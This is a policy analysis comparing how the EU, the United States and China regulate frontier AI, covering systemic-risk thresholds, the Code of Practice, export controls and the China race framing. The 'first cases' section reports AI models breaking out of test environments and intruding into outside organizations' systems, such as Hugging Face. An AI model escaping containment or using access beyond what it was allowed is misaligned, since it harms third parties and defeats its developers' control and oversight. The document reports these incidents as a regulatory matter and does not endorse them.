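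### Which models count as a systemic risk

All developers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Act adds stricter duties for systemic-risk models, which are capable enough to do large-scale harm, for example to public health or security.

The main test is how much computing went into training. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold because of its abilities or impact, and it can change the threshold as the technology develops.

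Engineers usually estimate the number of operations with a simple formula:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, each parameter is used in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four when the training process corrects it. These add up to the 6.

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

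6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is nearly four times the threshold. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token, so the estimate counts only those. With 14.8 trillion tokens, the result is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a third of the threshold. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, but for R1 to reach the threshold, that extra training would have needed twice as much computing as V3, which is very unlikely.

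DeepSeek's R1, the model that alarmed US officials in January 2025, therefore probably falls outside the presumption of systemic risk. A computing threshold is easy to apply, but it can miss an efficiently trained model. The Commission would have to designate such a model individually for the systemic-risk rules to apply.

### Duties and fines

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can happen before training ends. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, on a website about the Act run by a nonprofit that works on AI risk, gives the wording of the additional duties. The developer has to:

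- evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behavior
- assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, release or use
- report serious incidents and possible remedies without undue delay
- secure the model and the computers it runs on.

The risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

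The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so €15 million is the maximum for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Under Article 101 of the EU's AI Act, the same maximum applies to a developer that gives the European Commission misleading information or refuses it access to a model. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must show the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

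### The Code of Practice

The Act states these duties briefly and leaves the details to a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies that sign the Code can show that they comply with the law by following the Code. Companies that don't sign must show compliance by other means, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

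The Code has chapters on transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models, and a Safety and Security chapter for systemic-risk models. Under the safety chapter, a developer writes a framework that defines levels of risk and the safeguards for each. It then examines each of these models for four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In most cases it must also bring in outside evaluators.

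The developer sends the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the model rules, a report explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must not continue developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced the risk. This is stricter than a duty to publish a plan, but the developer still writes its own definition of "acceptable". The AI Office can challenge that definition, though how effectively it can do so depends largely on how well its staff understand the tests.

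The chapter also gives developers two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. A model copying its own weights to an outside computer counts as a cybersecurity breach.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists the signatories. In September 2026 the main developers stood as follows:

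| What they signed | Developers |
|---|---|
| The whole Code | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and 15 others |
| The safety chapter only | xAI |
| Nothing | Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, ByteDance, Tencent |

No major Chinese developer has signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Meta refused in July 2025, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI accepted the safety chapter but called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Its complaint was mainly about copyright. Several of the companies that compete hardest with one another still accepted common safety commitments, knowing that Meta and the Chinese developers had not.

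### What the AI Office can demand

The duties on models have applied since August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office could only talk to developers about them. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model, and order a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict or recall the model. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a Commission notice, still describes technical discussions with developers as the "first tool of choice".

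The European Commission has an unusually broad right of access to AI models. A regulation that took effect on August 10 allows it to ask for a model's weights, source code and the infrastructure it runs on, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission can ask for more access than the developer gives its own employees. It can also have the developer turn off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators did, which makes it harder for the company to learn the tests and train a model to pass them. In urgent cases, the Commission can impose temporary measures before it opens formal proceedings, such as keeping a model off the market.

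The office may not have enough people to use these powers widely. It has more than 140 staff, of whom just over 40 work in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the office, and employees of AI companies can report violations through a confidential channel.

### The first cases

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic's models had also entered three outside organizations' systems during tests. Yicai reported that Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned about the OpenAI incident from "a company blog post". If so, the duty to report incidents did not give the Commission the early warning it was meant to provide.

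The Commission was already in talks with both companies before its new powers began, Foo reported on July 31 in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On August 24 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*), almost one for every member of the safety unit.

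The Commission's tone hardened on September 11, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to get their models under control and said the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether a model could break out of the environment it runs in.

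Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over some documents, but that the AI Office found them insufficient (summarized in Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). By early December the Commission was assessing the companies' answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg reported that formal cases could open that month, though the decision might slip into January (cited in Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*).

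The Commission might not win. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the escapes. But the duty to reduce systemic risks explicitly includes risks from a model's development. The Commission could also argue that a test stops being exempt research when the model attacks a real company. The exemption is most helpful to a developer that had not yet released the model involved. The companies may have another defense, because the incidents happened before the Commission could fine anyone.

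If the lawyers are right, any developer, not just these two companies, could run a dangerous model internally for months, and the Act would apply only once the model was released. The Code is meant to close that gap by covering development and internal use, but companies that haven't signed it can say they never agreed to this.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus. The new law mainly delays the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, decides who gets a loan or marks exams. These rules were due to apply in August 2026 and now start on December 2, 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, the start date moves from August 2027 to August 2, 2028.

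When the European Commission proposed the changes, it said that consultations during 2025 had revealed practical problems. One was delay by national governments. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be the contact point for supervision, a step due in August 2025. Without the changes, companies would have faced new duties in countries where no one was ready to supervise them.

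The Omnibus left in place the duties on general-purpose models and the bans on the most harmful uses, such as AI that manipulates people or unfairly scores them. Since August 2026, companies have had to tell chatbot users that they are talking to a machine and to label deepfakes. Developers whose systems were already on the market had until December 2 to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content. A new ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect the same day.

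A frontier developer therefore gained very little from the delay. It mostly helped banks, employers, hospitals and the companies that sell software to them.

### How European authorities treated DeepSeek

European authorities have acted against DeepSeek mainly under data protection law, which predates the AI Act. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked the company what personal data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The authority called this answer completely insufficient and ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores.

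In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as illegal content. Kamp said that DeepSeek was sending German users' data to China without proving that the data would have the protection EU law requires. The two American companies then had to decide whether to remove the app. In July 2025 the Czech government banned DeepSeek's products in its public administration, citing security.

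In another Italian case, the country's competition authority investigated whether DeepSeek had warned users clearly enough that its chatbot could invent facts. It closed the case in January 2026 after the company promised better warnings.

None of these authorities asked whether DeepSeek's models could escape human control or help someone build a weapon. Chinese companies were not the only ones affected by such measures, since Italy had temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023, also over personal data. But Chinese services do face a higher legal barrier, because the EU has a general arrangement for sending personal data to the United States and none for sending it to China.

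The actions against the app also did not affect DeepSeek's published weights, so a European company can run R1 on its own servers without sending data to China. Because R1 was released before August 2025, DeepSeek has until August 2027 to meet the AI Act's duties for the model.

### Do the rules hold back European companies?

In July 2025, more than 40 heads of European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the EU to pause important parts of the AI Act for two years. They said unclear and overlapping rules threatened Europe's ability to compete. Mistral nevertheless agreed to sign the Code of Practice that month.

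Defenders of the Act can reply that its strictest duties fall mostly on foreign companies. The European Commission said in 2025 guidance that only "a handful of companies" developed systemic-risk models, and most of the leading ones are American. A European startup that trains a smaller model has only the basic duties. If it adapts someone else's model, it counts as the developer under the Commission's guidelines only if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

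The timing also counts against blaming regulation for Europe's position, because American developers were far ahead before any of the model duties applied. A lack of funding is a more obvious cause. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, a tiny fraction of what the largest American companies plan to spend on AI in 2026. The prospect of regulation may have put off some investors, but it probably doesn't explain much of that gap.

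The complaint is more convincing about the rules for high-risk uses. Europe has many companies that make medical devices, cars and industrial software, and they would have had to follow those rules whether or not they trained a model. The Omnibus gave them more time to comply but did not remove the duties.

Putting most of the burden on foreign developers has drawbacks. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* reports that the Trump administration has increasingly criticized the EU's digital rules, while researchers and civil society groups have urged the Commission to enforce the Act "with confidence and resolve". A foreign developer can also keep a product out of Europe. Meta did this in 2024 with versions of Llama that could interpret images, blaming unpredictable European regulation. European companies then couldn't use a tool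 available to their competitors elsewhere, even though no regulator had ordered Meta to withhold it.

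## Where do the three systems differ, and where do they agree?

China, the United States and the European Union differ most in which dangers they regulate and when they step in. China checks public AI services before launch, mainly for the content of their answers. The EU makes developers of the most capable models look for catastrophic risks and reduce them, while American state laws mostly make developers publish their plans for doing so. In 2026 all three also had to deal with models that are good at hacking.

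### One model in three cities

Kestrel is a hypothetical frontier model that can work as an agent and is very good at finding software weaknesses and writing code to exploit them. Its developer earns more than $500 million a year and wants to publish the weights for anyone to download and run a public agent service on the model. The developer could be in Beijing, San Francisco or Paris. If it is in Paris, it has signed the EU's Code of Practice.

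In practice, most developers in this position are Chinese. In *China's AI Policies*, Jernite, Chen and colleagues counted the organizations that had published an original model of at least 250 billion parameters on the Hugging Face platform since the start of 2025, and found 15 in China, 4 in the United States and 8 elsewhere.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is a real model much like Kestrel. Z.ai released it on August 14, 2026, and published the weights two weeks later. According to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026), CAISI found that it was better at hacking than any other open-weight model CAISI had evaluated, and about four months behind the American frontier. In one of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 completed an attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview.

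For Kestrel, the rules in late 2026 work out as follows:

| Question | Beijing | San Francisco | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the developer do before release? | Register the export of the weights; file the public service with the CAC | Publish a safety framework and a report on the model | Notify the Commission, reduce systemic risks and send the AI Office a report |
| Who tests the model? | The developer, under a national standard | The developer, and federal agencies if it agrees | The developer and usually outside evaluators; the AI Office can run its own tests |
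| Which risks count? | Unacceptable content for the service; hacking and sensitive data for the export | Mass casualties, major cyberattacks and loss of control in state law; hacking in the federal framework | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control |
| What can the public read? | The model's name and filing number | The framework and the report | A summary of the training data, and sometimes of the safety documents |
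| Who can stop the release? | The CAC for the service, the commerce ministry for the export | No one under the AI laws; the Commerce Department through an export order | The European Commission |
| What can the developer contest in court? | Refusals and penalties, at least on paper | State fines, and export orders on narrow grounds | The Commission's orders and fines |

Only the Beijing developer has to wait for officials' acceptance before it can launch. The Paris developer must do more safety work, but it can launch once it has sent its report. The San Francisco developer can publish its documents and the weights on the same day.

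The public learns most about Kestrel when it is based in San Francisco, although American officials may know less about it than European ones. The AI Office can demand the weights and the source code, but most of what it receives stays confidential. The CAC also collects far more than it publishes. According to Jernite and colleagues, the filings it collects include a model's size, architecture and training data sources.

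The American developer in the last row of the table has narrower grounds for going to court than it would have in Paris. The statute behind export orders excludes the usual court review of agency decisions, so the developer would have to argue that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. In Paris it could challenge the Commission's order in the EU's courts. Chinese law lets companies sue over administrative penalties, but Alibaba and Didi both publicly accepted their large fines.

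No one can recall published weights, so an official who wants to stop Kestrel has to act before the upload. Of the three governments, only China's has a compulsory procedure for that stage.

### Controlling the weights or controlling access

That procedure is new. Until October 2026, Kestrel's weights would have fallen outside China's AI rules, which cover services and not downloads. On October 16, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of those that China bans or restricts for export. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that exporters have had to register certain transfers since that day, although the list was still a draft. This export registration is separate from the CAC's registration of apps. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) reports that on October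 22 a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV announced that the two companies had completed the export registration and could release models openly and license them abroad.

Kestrel's treatment would depend on how officials classify it. The draft prohibits the export of AI that generates or alters malicious code, but only restricts the export of AI that helps find vulnerabilities. Kestrel does both, as good hacking models usually do, because the surest way to prove that a flaw is real is to write code that exploits it. The developer couldn't publish the weights if officials called Kestrel a generator of malicious code, but could publish them with a license if they called it a vulnerability finder. The commerce ministry has promised simpler licensing for open-source exports.

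The draft does not cover online access. Foreigners could still use Kestrel through an API, a website or an app, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026). Beijing had considered going further. In July officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to China's best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

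The US government did the opposite in June, when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, whose weights Anthropic had never published. A developer in Beijing could therefore sell customers abroad the use of Kestrel's hacking skills but might not be able to give the model away. If the developer were in San Francisco, US officials might object to the sale as well.

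The Chinese ministries seem to be protecting a technology, while the Commerce Department was trying to keep a dangerous ability from foreign users. However, China's commerce ministry says it also wants to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure. The draft's exemption for online access makes it less effective for that purpose, although the developer of an online service can at least watch for misuse and close a customer's account.

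The Beijing developer could also publish a weaker version. MiniMax did this with its M4 model in December 2026. It restricted some capabilities in the public release and said it would provide them only to a limited set of domestic research institutions (Ma, 2026, *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*). It is unclear whether officials asked for this.

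### Do Bradford's three models fit?

*Digital Empires* (Bradford, 2024) calls American regulation market-driven, Chinese regulation state-driven and European regulation rights-driven. Bradford developed these labels for the whole digital economy, including privacy, competition and social media. The American Bazaar reported that she still used them at the India AI Impact Summit in 2026.

Parts of the Kestrel case fit the three systems well. The San Francisco developer doesn't need permission from anyone and can decline federal tests. The Beijing developer has to show that its service won't undermine the state. The EU's definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, and European authorities have pursued DeepSeek mainly over personal data.

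But it was the market-driven United States that forced a frontier model offline. Bradford's American model does let the government step in to protect national security. Almost any powerful AI model can help with hacking, though, so an official could now cite national security to stop most frontier releases. Anthropic complained in June that the government's standard would halt new models across the industry, according to *Anthropic Pauses Foreign AI Access Over US Directive* (2026). Washington lifted the controls within three weeks, which supports Bradford's model. Federal agencies have also begun to set conditions on political content, but only for the models they buy, which must be "truth-seeking and ideologically neutral".

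The Chinese state let Z.ai publish GLM-5.3. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argues that Beijing can stop such releases and must have found the risks of earlier ones acceptable. Webster doubts that officials fear dissidents with downloaded models, because the best models need expensive hardware and the state already watches the platforms where a dissident could reach many people. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are more likely to change officials' minds. The October draft has two entries on hacking, which suggests he was right.

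Liability law doesn't fit the Chinese label well either. Suppose Kestrel, working as an agent, breaks into a company's network. Under the Supreme People's Court's guidance, the developer pays only if it was at fault, which is not the rule one would expect from a state that wanted to control its developers through the courts. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, adds that, under the official commentary, developers and providers should take more care as a system becomes more autonomous. Kestrel's developer would therefore have a harder time defending itself than the maker of a simple chatbot.

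In 2026 the EU postponed its rules on high-risk uses of AI, which protect individuals most directly. It kept the duties on frontier models, which are mostly about public safety. In a 2025 reply to reviewers of her book, Bradford warned that the greatest threat to the European model might be the EU's own fading commitment to it. She also accepted that the US government was copying parts of China's approach, such as export controls.

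The labels still describe how each government handles ordinary consumer technology. They poorly describe how each handles a model like Kestrel, because all three treat advanced hacking as a security matter. In *The Geopolitics of Digital Regulation*, a review of Bradford's book and two others, Huq (2025) also doubts that national ideas about markets or rights explain regulation as well as competition between states does. The treatment of Kestrel supports Huq's view.

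### Is the West one regulatory bloc?

AI regulation in the West comes from at least three separate authorities: the EU, the US federal government and the American states. On catastrophic risk, California is closer to the EU than to the federal government. California and the EU both have binding rules that cover loss of control, and both expect large developers to have a safety framework and report serious incidents. The federal framework is voluntary and covers only hacking. The main difference between California and the EU is that only the EU can order a developer to withdraw a model.

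Colorado went further in copying Europe. Huq points out that its 2024 AI law resembles the AI Act because it sorts uses of AI by risk and attaches duties to each level. According to Jernite and colleagues, xAI has challenged the law in court and the Justice Department has intervened in the case. A Beijing developer doesn't face this kind of conflict between levels of government, because a local rule in China is invalid if it contradicts national law.

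The United States did not treat Europe as an ally in June, when its order on Anthropic's models put an engineer in Paris in the same position as one in Shanghai. The EU is reportedly preparing its first AI Act cases against two American companies. Bradford had hoped that the United States and the EU would regulate technology together to counter China, but she wrote in 2025 that such a coalition no longer seemed achievable.

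No Western authority requires a chatbot to pass a test of loyalty to the state before launch, and a developer can realistically sue any of them. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly assessed the hacking skills of China's Kimi K3, but Britain is outside the EU. This common ground is too limited to make the West a unit that steers its developers, as claim 1 of the race framing requires. That claim is only partly true of China and has even less support in the West.

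### Is China lax or strict?

China regulates chatbots more strictly than the West does, but it barely regulates catastrophic risks from AI. People who disagree about how strict China is are usually thinking of different parts of the system.

While Kestrel is still in training, China is the most permissive of the three, because the CAC's rules impose no requirements until the developer offers a service to the public. During training, the Paris developer may already have to notify the Commission, and the San Francisco developer has to send California regular summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of the model.

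China becomes the strictest of the three when the agent service launches, because only the Beijing developer has to pass a content test before launching. But that test would not measure Kestrel's ability to hack.

In September 2026, the Beijing developer could have uploaded the weights with fewer AI-specific duties than its counterparts in San Francisco or Paris. If the October draft becomes final, the ministries could ban the upload because of Kestrel's capabilities. California cannot ban a release on those grounds. The Commission can, but it would have to open a case against the particular model.

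American politicians who argue that safety rules would hand the lead to an unregulated China overlook China's binding rules on AI. Citing China as proof that strict safety rules are compatible with fast progress is just as misleading, because most of those rules have not been about the risks that worry Western safety advocates.

### Where the rules are becoming alike

The three systems agree most easily on labeling. China and the EU require AI-generated content to carry marks that software can detect. A 2024 California law requires the largest providers to embed hidden marks in images, video and audio. The rules differ in detail, but one technical system could probably satisfy most of them.

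Rules for AI companions are also similar. A California law requires operators of companion chatbots to send a break reminder at least every three hours to users they know are minors. China's December 2025 draft proposed a reminder after two hours of continuous use, for adults as well. The EU has no law specifically on AI companions, though its ban on harmful manipulation covers some of the same behavior.

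All three systems have deadlines for reporting incidents, but they cover different kinds. California, New York and the EU's Code set deadlines of one to fifteen days for serious incidents, including some cases in which a model escapes its developer's control. China's deadlines are shorter, as little as four hours for most companies since November 2025, but they apply to ordinary cybersecurity incidents that damage networks or data. If Kestrel broke out of a test without harming anyone, the Beijing developer probably wouldn't have to report it. China and the United States did agree in September 2026 to set up a channel for telling each other about incidents with advanced AI.

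Huq predicted in 2025 that conflict between China and the United States would limit agreement to less important questions. Rules on labels and AI companions fit that prediction, since they demand little of a frontier developer and don't affect which country leads. But the conflict has made the two governments more alike in how they deal with hacking. Both have turned to export law, which is meant to keep a technology from foreigners and doesn't require the developer to show that it can control the model.

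## Are China and the United States racing for the same thing?

The leading American developers are trying to build AGI, while China's government mainly wants AI to make factories, hospitals and offices more productive. But the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also say they are pursuing AGI, and the best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones. Claim 2 of the race framing, that both blocs have the same goal, is therefore mostly wrong about the two states and partly right about the companies.

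### How the idea of a race took hold

The Chinese plan that alarmed Washington in 2017 describes AI as a contest between countries. The State Council called AI "a new focus of international competition" and wanted a "first-mover advantage" for China. *Full Translation* (Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017) gives the plan's goal for 2030 as making China "the world's primary AI innovation center".

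The plan's measurable targets, however, were for industry size. By 2030 China's core AI industry was to exceed 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion at the time), and related industries 10 trillion. The State Council hoped that AI would help with a slowing economy and an aging population. It also admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory and high-end chips.

American defense circles took notice at once. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. In 2021 its 15 members concluded that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". According to Transformer, the commission wanted the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and the government to tighten export controls on chipmaking equipment.

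The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Over the next two years, the idea spread among American officials that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would let whoever built it first dominate for good. Axios reporters later wrote that in private conversations the administration's leaders always came back to China. According to an excerpt in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), the leaders calculated every move "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch".

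The Trump administration kept the idea of a race and titled its July 2025 *AI Action Plan* "Winning the Race", although several of its advisers doubted that AGI was near.

### What companies asked for

Technology companies have used competition with China to argue against regulation since at least 2018. That year Mark Zuckerberg testified before the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He warned that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". The hearing was about privacy at Facebook, so it helped him to turn the discussion to China.

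Other companies wanted government contracts. Scale AI, a data company, won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022. Alexandr Wang, then its head, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. In January 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, Wang ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War".

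California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required developers to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. His main stated reason was that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used for anything risky. The warnings about China may therefore not have decided the veto.

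In March 2025 OpenAI applied the argument to almost everything it wanted from the government. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the company's submission on the *AI Action Plan*, with at least one in every policy proposal. There Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, asked for protection from state laws on frontier models, naming SB 1047 as an example. OpenAI also wanted to keep training on copyrighted material and wanted the government to support new data centers and use more AI.

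In the submission, Lehane made the serious point that American states can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, so a strict law might burden only the American companies. His claims that DeepSeek was "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled" were weaker, because it had no state investors at the time.

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* analyzes Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024 and finds that industry witnesses first linked light regulation to American values, and that several senators then took up the theme. By May 2025 both parties were using it. At a hearing that Abiri cites, the Republican Ted Cruz said America had to beat China in the AI race, and the Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". OpenAI's Sam Altman asked the same committee for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down".

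None of this shows that the companies were wrong. People with something to sell can still describe a real danger, and some of them clearly believed what they said. Some observers with no AI product to sell also see a race. The historian Niall Ferguson, for example, describes "two barely controlled AI races", one between a handful of companies and one between the superpowers (Ferguson 2026).

### One race, opposite chip policies

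American officials have used the race to justify both keeping chips from China and selling them there. The Biden administration thought AGI might come soon and give its first owner lasting power. On that view, every advanced chip that reached China was a risk. Chan (2026), in testimony to a House committee, describes two sets of rules, from October 2022 and October 2023, that restricted exports of AI chips and the tools for making them.

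Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser in the Trump White House, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". If AGI is not imminent, the United States wins when the rest of the world relies on American technology, and a Chinese developer that buys Nvidia chips is a customer. David Sacks argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to make its own. Nvidia, which earns money from the sales, agreed.

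In the summer of 2025, the Trump administration promised to win the AI race while letting Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) examines this combination. Later that year, Trump met Xi and said he would also allow sales of the more powerful H200. The government began approving H200 exports case by case in January 2026. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, then pressed his staff to approve them faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

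Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). In mid-November Washington changed direction again and tightened the rules to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in data centers abroad, as Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026) reports. Trump was due to visit China that week, and Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) describes divisions within the administration over chip sales. Nvidia announced a day later, without giving a reason, that it was no longer shipping the licensed chips. Beijing's own limits on imports may have contributed as much as American policy.

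Rendall and colleagues conclude from the loosened controls that the US government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race. Another possible explanation is that its officials had different goals. An official who expects AGI soon and one who cares about market share can both promise to beat China, yet disagree about whether to allow a shipment of chips. The US government has not settled on one goal, whereas Claim 2 assumes that it shares one with China.

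Chan thinks the controls have worked in the short term by making it harder for Chinese developers to get enough computing power. They also gave Chinese chipmakers customers. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, but by 2025 domestic companies had 41 percent, and Huawei accounted for about half of that.

### What Beijing plans and pays for

If China's leaders were trying to reach AGI first, their main AI policy would probably mention it. The "AI Plus" plan, which the State Council issued in August 2025, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. Its main targets are for new kinds of smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 percent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer that the Communist Party has long judged AI by what it can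 do for the party's economic, political and social goals within about five years.

China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 says the government will "explore pathways toward the development" of AGI, in a passage on encouraging new kinds of AI. Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, points out that the same passage deals with "general-purpose large models" separately. In 2017 the Chinese term for AGI could safely be read as AI with many uses, but here it probably means something closer to what Americans call AGI. However, the plan's executive summary leaves AGI out. Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning that its leaders are interested but don't expect AGI to arrive soon and change everything.

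Spending is better evidence of China's goals than wording is. In early 2025 the newsletter ChinaTalk staged a debate between a "Believer" and a "Skeptic" on whether China was racing to AGI. The Skeptic made the stronger case, mostly with evidence about money and chips. China had added an estimated 1 million or more AI chips in 2024, enough for several of the 100,000-chip clusters that American companies were building, but it had spread them across many small data centers, and some sat idle. When the industry ministry included "AGI" in a funding round, it listed AGI alongside the metaverse, and the projects aimed for centers with just 1,024 chips.

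The Believer's best financial example was a promise by the Bank of China, a state bank, to put 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) into AI over five years. That is about $28 billion a year, spread across chips, robots, drones, new materials and biological manufacturing as well as models. OpenAI and its partners had announced plans to spend about $100 billion a year on Stargate, a single data center project.

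Private Chinese companies also spend less than American ones. Chan compares Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion over three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. But the best-known Chinese startups have more money than they did in early 2025, as DeepSeek's funding rounds in 2026 show. Low spending also may not reflect what a company wants. The Believer argued that Chinese companies would build huge clusters if the United States let them buy the chips.

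That objection works less well for the government than for companies. The government has shown with chips how it pursues something it badly wants, and it has not yet made a comparable effort to build AGI. Chan describes China's effort to make its own chips as "Manhattan Project-like". The state has put a further $47 billion into a national chip fund and supports companies at nearly every stage of production, and its latest Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American controls.

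### The case that Beijing wants AGI

Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that this reading misunderstands Chinese planning, in which the party pursues breakthroughs in general AI and wide use of AI together. Each helps the other, because adoption brings in money and public support, and breakthroughs free China from dependence on foreign technology. On this view, a plan that emphasizes using AI in factories and hospitals doesn't show that the leadership is indifferent to AGI.

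The Jamestown Foundation's best evidence comes from local governments. In 2020 the city of Beijing, with national ministries, backed the new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. In 2023 the city promised to pool computing power, fund research on large models and explore "new paths toward AGI". Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI, and in April 2025 Shanghai listed five kinds of research under the heading of AGI, including robotics and AI modeled on the brain.

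The evidence about the national leadership is much weaker. A Jamestown Foundation article quotes Xi urging scientists in 2018 to enter uncharted areas of AI, and telling the Politburo in April 2025 to seize the opportunity and win the advantage. The article notes that Xi did not use the term AGI in 2018 but says the speech presupposed an ambition to build it. By that reasoning, almost any speech about advanced technology could count as evidence of the same ambition. The passages it quotes from the AI Plus plan are about agents and large models for science. The article also contradicts itself about the 2017 plan. It quotes a passage in which the State Council mentioned "general artificial intelligence" but later says that policy in 2017 and 2018 avoided the term.

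Chinese scientists may have more influence on this question than the party documents suggest. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, briefed the Politburo at the April 2025 session. According to Qian, Zheng expects AGI not only to process data but also to sense its surroundings, including people, and adjust its behavior to them. Qian also finds that the Five-Year Plan's list of research areas closely follows what leading scientists had been saying about how to reach AGI.

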